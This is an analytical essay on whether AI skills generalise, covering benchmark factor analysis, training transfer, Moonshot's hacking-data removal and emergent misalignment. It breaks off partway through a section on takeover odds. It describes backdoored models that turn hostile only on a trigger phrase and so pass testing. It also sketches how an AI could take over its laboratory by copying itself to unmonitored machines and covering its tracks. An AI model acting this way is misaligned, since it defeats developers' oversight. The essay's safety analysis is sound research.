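In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected AI to gain its abilities mainly through self-improvement. An AI would become good enough at programming to make itself better at programming, and its other abilities would rise sharply as a result. By the group chat of September 2021, he had changed part of this view. He said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power.

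Yudkowsky took this as a defeat for Hanson, and to a large extent it was. Large language models are the sort of long-run evidence that the reader of the 2017 exchange had asked for. They gained one ability after another, mostly because developers gave fairly simple designs more data and computing power, and they did not need separate hand-built parts for each subject. Hanson's other doubt, about whether one small team could get far ahead of the rest of the world, has held up better. Several companies have built general-purpose models of similar strength, and each has stayed ahead only briefly.

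But the same evidence also led Yudkowsky to concede that AI might stay at an interesting but not superintelligent level for a while before any intelligence explosion began, if scale alone could take a system to human level or somewhat beyond without the self-improvement and other tricks that had once seemed necessary. Yudkowsky was not sure that this would help. Still, developers would have time to study systems that are general but can still be beaten, which they would not have if a program went from weak to unstoppable by rewriting itself.

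Yudkowsky's guess about which systems these would be was less accurate. In the same chat, he expected a general AI to look more like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, than like the language model GPT-3, because MuZero improved when given more computing power and GPT-3 did not. Developers have since combined the two approaches by taking a language model trained on human writing and training it further with reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a computer can check. General-purpose models therefore now use AlphaZero's method of learning, although AlphaZero's chess network still cannot play shogi.

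## Do AI skills rise together across different tasks?

An AI model's skills may all draw on one underlying ability, in which case a model that gets better at hacking will probably get better at planning too. If the skills are separate, a model could become very good at hacking while remaining very bad at planning. Researchers have looked for this underlying ability by comparing many models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. But this is weaker evidence for a single ability than it appears, and one skill could still be far ahead of the rest.

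### Extracting a general factor

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

To apply the method to AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then take three steps:

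1. They rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1.
2. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no such relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.
3. They find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This is the first principal component.

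The component is a general factor if its weights are all positive and it accounts for much of the table's total variance. One number per model then captures most of the differences between models.

A simple case shows where the size of this factor comes from. Suppose there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation, r. The best weights are then equal, and the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total is K, and the first component's share is

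(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks whose scores had an average correlation of 0.79. If every pair correlated at exactly that level, a general factor would explain (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or about 81%, of the variance in scores. The measured share was 79.4%. A large general factor is therefore mostly a result of the scores being correlated, not a second piece of evidence that AI skills rise together.

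In this formula, the share also depends on the number of tests, which makes shares from different studies hard to compare. If every correlation is 0.5, the first component accounts for 54% of the variance with 12 tests but 62.5% with four. With four unrelated tests, it still accounts for 25%.

### How closely benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does.

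Some of these comparisons used as few as five models, and the results depend heavily on the models' ages. Almost any test will rank GPT-2 XL, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. Benchmarks will therefore produce similar rankings of models released over many years, even if their rankings of this month's releases would differ.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of similar data. The first component captured about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive and of similar size. A second, much smaller component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at office tasks and operating a computer but badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch named the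 component "Claudiness".

Many models in this dataset lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases. This is a reasonable way to fill a table, but it can't reveal an unusual strength that nobody has tested.

Zhu avoided the problem by using only configurations, meaning a model at a particular effort setting, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. That left 96 of 548. The data, taken on July 6, 2026, came from a public leaderboard whose operator runs every model through the same tests. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tasks that use tools, and the others cover subjects such as science, coding and following instructions. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated.

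Zhu then tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from newer models being better at everything. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Comparing each child with others of the same age would remove most of the correlation. Similarly, Zhu subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, and analysed what was left.

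For this comparison, Zhu used factor analysis, which separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. With three factors, adjusting for the models' age reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop was −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Counting each underlying model only once gave a drop of 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models have better data and training methods. A large general factor still remains among models of about the same age.

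But the single factor doesn't capture everything. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small and disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, but it suggests that models have somewhat different skill profiles. The work benchmarks did not, however, form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

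Other studies have found general factors in quite different kinds of tests. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic subjects. The subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across models.

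*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) contains a possible exception. One factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 standard benchmarks. But about ten models also took a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of human abstract reasoning in which the solver works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. Their scores had a correlation of just 0.09 with their average on the standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is only a reason to test more models.

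### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. The evidence comes from four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. The models are grouped into four periods by release date.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
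| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that all the laboratories used the same method in 2023, training bigger models on more data. Then some began to focus on models that reason at length before answering, and others on tools or code.

The explanation is plausible, but the fall from 92% to 64% is poor evidence for it, because the last period contains only four models. Krakauer checked the middle two periods by shuffling each column of scores thousands of times, which removes any real relationship between the tests. With seven models, the shuffled scores produced a first component of about 64% or more one time in twenty. With four models, a result that high would occur by chance more often, and Krakauer acknowledges that the check can't be applied to the last period. The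 tests may also have become too easy. Once the best models are all close to full marks, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

A version of the analysis with a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science, is somewhat better evidence. The first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, each of which had seven models. When Krakauer pooled 19 models from all periods, the share was 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time. So the general factor may have weakened in 2024, but it was still large.

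Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models get better at some things at the expense of others, but the arithmetic would produce this result anyway. If the component weights the five tests equally, each model's five remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below it on another. If the remainders also have the same spread on every test, their average correlation has to be −1/4, close to the observed −0.24. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate science, and arithmetic with coding. These correlations are more informative, and suggest two clusters of skill beneath the general factor.

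### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because scores on different benchmarks are so closely correlated, Epoch AI combines them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index links 41 benchmarks through the models that have been tested on several of them. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B help to place all three on the same scale. An average of the scores would not work, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks and a score of 60% means much more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one.

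Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply, but is less useful for comparing models far above or below it.

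Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores, and reports a range of uncertainty for each model. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Unlike degrees, points on the index may not represent equal amounts of anything. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, points out that the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula, and that other curves can fit the scores equally well. Changing the curve would alter the size of particular gaps but hardly change the overall picture. The essay's larger point is that people design and choose benchmarks to separate the current models, so a trend in the index partly reflects which tests they happened to build.

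The index also leaves out differences between skills. Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and used it on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For simplicity, they assumed that a single number can describe a model's capabilities, though they say this is "of course not the case". The method still worked fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results. But the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

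Epoch also publishes indices for particular domains to show such differences. A model might have a general score of 155 but do as well at mathematics as a typical model with 160. The general index barely covered hacking, one of the skills that matter most for control over developers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to make a separate index for it. A laboratory that watched only the general score could therefore miss a large improvement in hacking.

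Even the cybersecurity index can't show whether hacking has improved faster than other skills in the long run, because Epoch rescales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The index would still show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models starting to do unusually well.

### Skills can rise together for separate reasons

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to do different work to improve each one, which they do because their customers want models that are good at many things.

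Suppose one team at a laboratory collects mathematics problems and another collects programming exercises, and neither team's data helps with the other's subject. Every new model will still be better at both. Adjusting for release date would not fully remove this correlation, since a rich laboratory can afford more data of every kind than a poor one in the same month. Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people for more than a century. The statistical factor certainly exists, but it may summarise many overlapping abilities without causing any of them.

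Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic work and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy such data if general training were enough. But specialised training could also improve other skills, and then the spending would fit the deep world too.

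Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) describes the question as still open, but mentions two results that favour some real generalisation. Models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has not disclosed and that developers were unlikely to have trained them on. They were also nearly as good at rebuilding software in rare programming languages as in common ones. However, both kinds of task are fairly close to reasoning and coding, which developers train heavily. A laboratory can't tell from benchmark scores whether skills generalise broadly or must be trained separately, so it can't tell whether it could leave out a dangerous one. Finding out would take experiments that train a model on one task and measure how its performance on others changes.

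### Correlated skills can be far apart

Suppose three successive models score 10, 50 and 90 on a hacking test, and 10, 12 and 14 on a planning test. The correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, because each rise in one comes with a proportional rise in the other. Yet the third model is excellent at hacking and terrible at planning. The first step of the analysis removes each test's average and spread, which also removes any information about which skill is ahead.

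A high correlation is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that one extreme skill could make a model dangerous. It is better evidence about how models compare with one another. The best model at coding, for example, will probably be among the better ones at mathematics too.

Even that comparison has many exceptions. If two skills have a correlation of 0.79 and scores follow a bell curve, a model that is exactly average at one has about a 5% chance of being more than one standard deviation above average at the other, or in roughly the top sixth. With dozens of models and many pairs of skills, there will be many gaps this large.

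### Systems and abilities missing from the data

Nearly all the systems in these studies are language models that can attempt every test. A Go program can't answer a chemistry question, so the studies leave it out. Epoch AI's index requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which a program with only one skill can't have. Epoch also warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own domain.

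A table of single-task systems would look different. If each of 12 programs got full marks on its own test and zero on the other 11, every pair of tests would have a correlation of −1/11, and there would be no general factor. The strong factor among language models describes only those models and gives no reason to think a better protein predictor will become a better hacker. Adding people to the table of language models would also change the result, since most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science impossible, while many models have shown the reverse.

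The choice of benchmarks is also selective. Ho and colleagues think theirs probably favour mathematics and reasoning. Some newer benchmarks involve long tasks in realistic software, which are relevant to making and carrying out plans. But a takeover would also require concealment, predicting how particular developers would react, and recovering after staff revoke access. A high score on 12 ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence of these abilities, especially if the abilities belong to a separate cluster of skills.

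*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes this limitation precise. A study of n models can detect at most n − 1 independent dimensions of ability, however many exist. It will also miss any ability that its benchmarks don't test or that hardly varies among the models. For example, a benchmark for hiding sabotage from a laboratory's staff would not help if all the tested models were equally bad at it, because their scores would be nearly identical. The benchmark would affect the analysis only once one of the models improved.

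## Does training on one task change behaviour on others?

Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on others matter to a laboratory because training might give its system a dangerous skill that nobody asked for, or change how the system tends to use the skills it already has.

### Forgetting old tasks and failing at new levels

For a long time, the best-known effect of training a network on a second task was catastrophic forgetting, which happens because the network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, reduced the damage by making the important weights harder to change. After the network has learned task A, their method estimates how much each weight matters to A, a quantity called F. While the network learns task B, the training algorithm then tries to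 minimise

(error on B) + (λ/2) Σ F (θ − θ_A)²,

where θ is a weight's current value, θ_A is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. A weight that A hardly uses can move freely, while an important one behaves as if a stiff spring were holding it in place. One network could then learn ten Atari games in turn and keep much of its skill at the earlier ones, though it did not play as well as ten separate networks.

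Some systems struggled even with new versions of the task they had practised. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents that had mastered hundreds of levels did much worse on new ones from the same generator. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but it remained even at 16,000.

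These agents started with random weights and learned one game, or a few games one after another. By contrast, pre-training gives a language model some ability at thousands of tasks before its developers train it on any one of them. Further training can strengthen those abilities as well as damage them.

### Rewarding correct answers

Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as equations with a known solution or programs that must pass a test. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, a checker scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

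Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. These scores set the direction and strength of the adjustment. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works by strengthening what the model can already do occasionally.

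In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test how far skills spread. They trained separate copies of a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), each on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the percentage-point change in each copy's score on a test from each domain.

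| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model improved at mathematics whichever task it was trained on, and practising logic problems helped almost as much as practising mathematics. But practising mathematics helped much less with logic. The copy trained on logic scored 98% on the logic test, while no other copy scored above 33%. The model also barely improved at puzzles unless it practised them.

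Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, somewhat less science, and little that resembled the logic problems or puzzles. Training on almost any task could then bring out its mathematical ability, but it would have had to learn the other skills more or less from scratch. They did not test this guess, though it fits how the method works.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning to finish its answers without learning any science. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing should score 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, presumably because many of its answers were unfinished or in a form the checker could not read. Training on mathematics raised this to 20%, which is still worse than guessing.

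Training on one domain after another could also lower scores. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell by 12.9 points. When they reversed the order, the science score was 2.5 points higher than after science training alone. Mixing the domains avoided most of the damage. On the logic test, a model trained on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic scored 95%, whereas one trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 64%, even though logic came last.

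Large developers appear to have learned this lesson. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot says on its Kimi website that it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro jointly on hundreds of domains and saw gains in all of them. That model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, around 700 times as many as the one Yang and colleagues used, so their figures may not hold for the largest systems.

### Learning from rewards and learning by imitation

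The training method can matter as much as the subject. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a larger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems and 14-billion-parameter model for both.

Training with rewards raised a model's average mathematics score from 28% to 54%, and training it to imitate detailed solutions raised the score to 50%. The two methods differed much more on four tests that require little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions. Before this training, the model averaged 45.7% on these tests. Training with rewards raised that to 53.2%, while the models trained by imitation fell to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on whether the solutions they copied included long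 reasoning. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 publicly available models.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model wrote itself, while imitation trains it to write like another model. Huan and colleagues found that the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed much closer to the original's choice of words, even on subjects outside mathematics. However, imitation did not damage everything. On a test of planning, the original model scored 10.7%, the one trained by reinforcement learning 65.4%, and the two trained by imitation 68.6% and 69.3%. Training on mathematics problems alone therefore produced a large rise in planning scores with either method, which is a concern for anyone worried about AI systems gaining control over their developers. But the test consists of short written problems, which are very different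 from the task of outwitting a security team.

In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the same 14-billion-parameter models and at smaller ones, dividing reasoning into five skills: calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. Imitation tended to make the models' skills more uneven. In one 4-billion-parameter model, it roughly tripled the score for spotting errors but pushed listing and simulation below their starting levels. Reinforcement learning kept the skills more even, but gains outside mathematics were limited, a less favourable conclusion than that of Huan and colleagues.

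Bai and colleagues also found that both methods changed about 98% of the larger model's parameters, by similar amounts. A developer therefore can't use the amount of change inside the network to predict how narrow an effect will be, and has to test the model on other subjects.

### Which parts of a skill carry over

A task may teach a network only the parts of a broader skill that the task needs. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, tested this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. In each round of an invented game, four weights land in five slots. A high total in the first slot turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds that the next round will be low, medium or high: ½, ¼ and ¼ when it is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. The networks learned to predict those odds but were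 not trained to report the totals.

Tsiokos then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal states. It could read the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had kept the information they needed and discarded the rest. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their predictions were wrong by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the differences between predicted and true odds. The two sets of odds are exactly 0.25 apart on this measure, so in the worst cases the networks did as badly as if they had the switch the wrong way round.

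In another experiment, Tsiokos started with a component that calculated every total correctly. A single update meant to improve the predictions introduced mistakes, unless Tsiokos blocked the update from changing that component. This is a small-scale example of catastrophic forgetting, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way. If they do, a system with one job will learn about the rest of the world only what that job requires, which supports the view that most single-task systems will stay harmless.

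General-purpose models can learn a way of working from narrow training that carries over to other tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. On three tests that included other subjects, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.2%, against 44.7% for a standard version without the tool. For 32-billion-parameter models, the figures were 62.0% and 51.8%. Giving the standard versions the tool without this training lowered their scores. The trained models had learned when to use a program for a calculation, which is also useful in chemistry, a subject their training did not cover.

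Similar evidence comes from a far larger system. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes the effect of training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks with reinforcement learning. The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time, according to labindex's *kimi k2.7 code*. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. One benchmark required it to build projects that take hours, longer than anything in its training, and the number it completed rose from 1 out of 20 to 5. The researchers concluded that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learned how to finish a job.

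All six benchmarks involved software, so the results are not evidence that training transfers to persuasion or office politics. But the model improved at long projects by practising shorter ones, and persistence is one of the abilities needed to take control of a laboratory.

Skills seem to transfer less easily to tasks without a checkable answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared two sources of reward in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: a checker that marks answers right or wrong, and a second network that rates their quality. Training on ordinary chat requests with the rating network improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Training with a checker improved performance on open-ended tasks much less. If the same is true of larger models, progress in mathematics and coding may bring only modest progress in strategy or persuasion,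 and developers would have to train those skills more directly.

### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking from the training data

Moonshot has provided the most direct evidence about a dangerous skill. It planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would let anyone download and modify the model. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want the model to exceed what AI could already do in cyberattacks, so it removed security-related material from the training but kept general coding.

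Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the result. The model received the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, along with the finished program and a short hint. To succeed, it had to run code of its own choosing on the target, with the usual defences switched on. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

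| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Training with the security material raised the score by 57.2 points, and training without it raised the score by 47.7 points, about five-sixths as much. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That might matter to an attacker who needs several break-ins in a row to succeed, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

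The original training included security tasks, so Maier slightly overstates the case in remarking that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. But Moonshot removed those tasks from the released version's training, and that version's score still more than doubled. The model must have learned most of the extra skill from something else, most likely the general coding, since finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing one.

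An important limitation of the experiment is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which could already hack to some extent, and Moonshot removed security material only from the later stages of training. A model that had never read anything about computer security might do much worse. Some relevant examples may also have remained in the later stages, since a lesson about preventing a memory error can also teach a model how to exploit one.

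The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the released model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only in June, so K3.1 Pro was not far behind the best models at hacking, even though Moonshot had removed the security material.

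This supports the argument that developers can't always give a system a useful skill without also giving it a dangerous one, at least for coding and hacking. The puzzles about islanders who lie or tell the truth show that some skills hardly spread, even to subjects that look similar. A laboratory could probably leave out a skill that depended on unusual knowledge, such as how to handle a particular virus, but it would have much more trouble removing one that consisted mostly of ordinary programming.

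### Learning the wrong goal

An agent's aims can also carry over into new situations in ways its developers did not expect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment described earlier, in which an agent playing the game CoinRun still navigated well but ignored a coin that had been moved.

In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and it had to collect keys to open them. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good habit. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had enough to open every chest.

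These were single-task agents, so the experiments show that even a very narrow system can acquire an aim its developers did not intend. But the aim was limited to the game, where the agent that collected too many keys could pursue only objects on the screen. The problem was also easy to reduce, since the coin agent failed less often when the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels.

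### From insecure code to hostile answers

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a language model to write insecure code can change how it answers unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, or suggested dangerous activities to a bored user.

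On eight questions the researchers had selected, the model gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how often an ordinary user would notice them. A smaller open-weight model, with 32 billion parameters, showed the effect more weakly.

The controls make the experiment persuasive. Copies fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, so neither fine-tuning itself nor code was the cause. In another control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. This almost eliminated the effect. Since only the requests had changed, what the model learned seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

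Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It gave hostile answers to unrelated questions almost only when they contained the phrase. A laboratory that did not know the phrase could have tested this model thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

Later work found the effect in many models and with much smaller changes to the network. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even a "rank-1 adapter" can cause it. With this adapter, the smallest of its type, developers change a table of weights only by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row.

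### Why would bad code make a model hostile?

One explanation is that the model already contains a hostile character. Pre-training data includes novels, arguments and crime reports, so a language model must learn to predict what villains would write. Fine-tuning on sabotage could make the model act more like a villain on every task, because strengthening that character is an easy way to make sabotage more likely.

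*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with experiments on a model's activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes text. The researchers found a small set of patterns in these numbers that was common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training and present before any of it. Removing the patterns from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

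Together these results are good evidence that the patterns help cause the behaviour, because the researchers could both prevent and produce it. Blocking the same patterns in the updates to the weights had almost no effect, leaving a rate of 26.6%, so a laboratory could choose a defence that sounds reasonable but does not work. The researchers also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over several subjects instead of one increased the effect.

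The new behaviour is more common on some subjects than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This also suggests that fine-tuning brings out something already present in the model. They tried several training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but had no clear success.

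Other researchers are less sure about both the cause and the size of the effect. Another language model usually judges which answers are misaligned, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with a different judge or a stricter threshold, even for the same answers. A model that has become worse at everything will also give some terrible advice, and the usual score does not distinguish this from a change in the model's aims. The paper therefore introduces a benchmark that measures capability and coherence alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour, and compares each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one.

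### Do aims spread more easily than skills?

Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that narrow training spreads harmful tendencies more readily than skills. Training on 5,000 mathematics problems left one model nearly as bad at puzzles as before, while training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code changed another model's statements about humanity. If this pattern is general, narrow training is less safe than it looks, because a system could acquire broadly harmful tendencies while its skills stay narrow.

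The comparison isn't quite fair, though. A model has to solve problems it previously got wrong to do better on a puzzle test, but it needs no new ability to write something hostile, since any language model can produce a villain's speech. The two experiments also used different training methods and different models, one far smaller than the other.

A simpler explanation for both results may be that fine-tuning brings out what a model learned in pre-training much more easily than it adds anything new. Training on almost anything improved mathematics, and training on insecure code led to hostility on other tasks, perhaps because the pre-training data already contained so much mathematics and so many villains. On this view, whether a skill or an aim spreads to other tasks depends mainly on how familiar it already was to the model. A rare skill would not spread, and a strange aim, such as a wish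 to collect keys, might not either.

Researchers could test this by training a model on a single narrow dataset, then measuring its skills and tendencies on the same range of other subjects. They would need to know roughly how much of the model's pre-training data covered each subject. If familiar skills spread as widely as familiar kinds of bad behaviour, there would be no special difference between skills and tendencies to explain.

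These results apply differently to narrow systems and general-purpose models. A Go program has no villainous persona for training to bring out, and learning Go won't make it better at hacking. A general-purpose model has been trained on text about both villains and hacking. Researchers have seen both kinds of spread from training on code, though in different models. General coding practice improved hacking, and training on a particular kind of bad code made answers hostile. Laboratories train their models heavily on code, so a batch of carelessly chosen programming examples could affect both a model's abilities and its tendencies at once.

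That would still fall well short of an attempt to take control. The hostile models gave alarming answers to some questions but ordinary answers to most, and insulting humanity is not the same as planning to act against it. Developers would also find it fairly easy to catch a model that behaved badly in one conversation out of five, unless it behaved well whenever they were likely to be testing it, like the version with the secret phrase.

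## Does unreliability protect developers?

A model would have to get many things right to take control of its laboratory. It might need to find a password, copy itself to an unmonitored machine, alter training code and cover its tracks. A mistake at any step could expose it, and AI systems still make mistakes often. This is one reason to expect flawed early systems to fail at several takeover attempts before any system succeeds.

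### The arithmetic of a long plan

Suppose that a takeover takes 100 steps, that every step has to succeed, and that the system has a 95% chance at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole plan is

q = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. That is reassuring if the system only tries once. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 95%.

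A system gets 500 attempts only if nobody stops it after the first few. Let d be the chance that the developers notice a failed attempt and prevent all further ones. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, or fails and alerts the developers with probability (1 − q)d. Otherwise it fails without anyone noticing, and the system tries again. The chance that the system succeeds before the developers stop it is therefore

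q / (q + (1 − q)d).

The table shows this chance for three levels of skill and three levels of vigilance.

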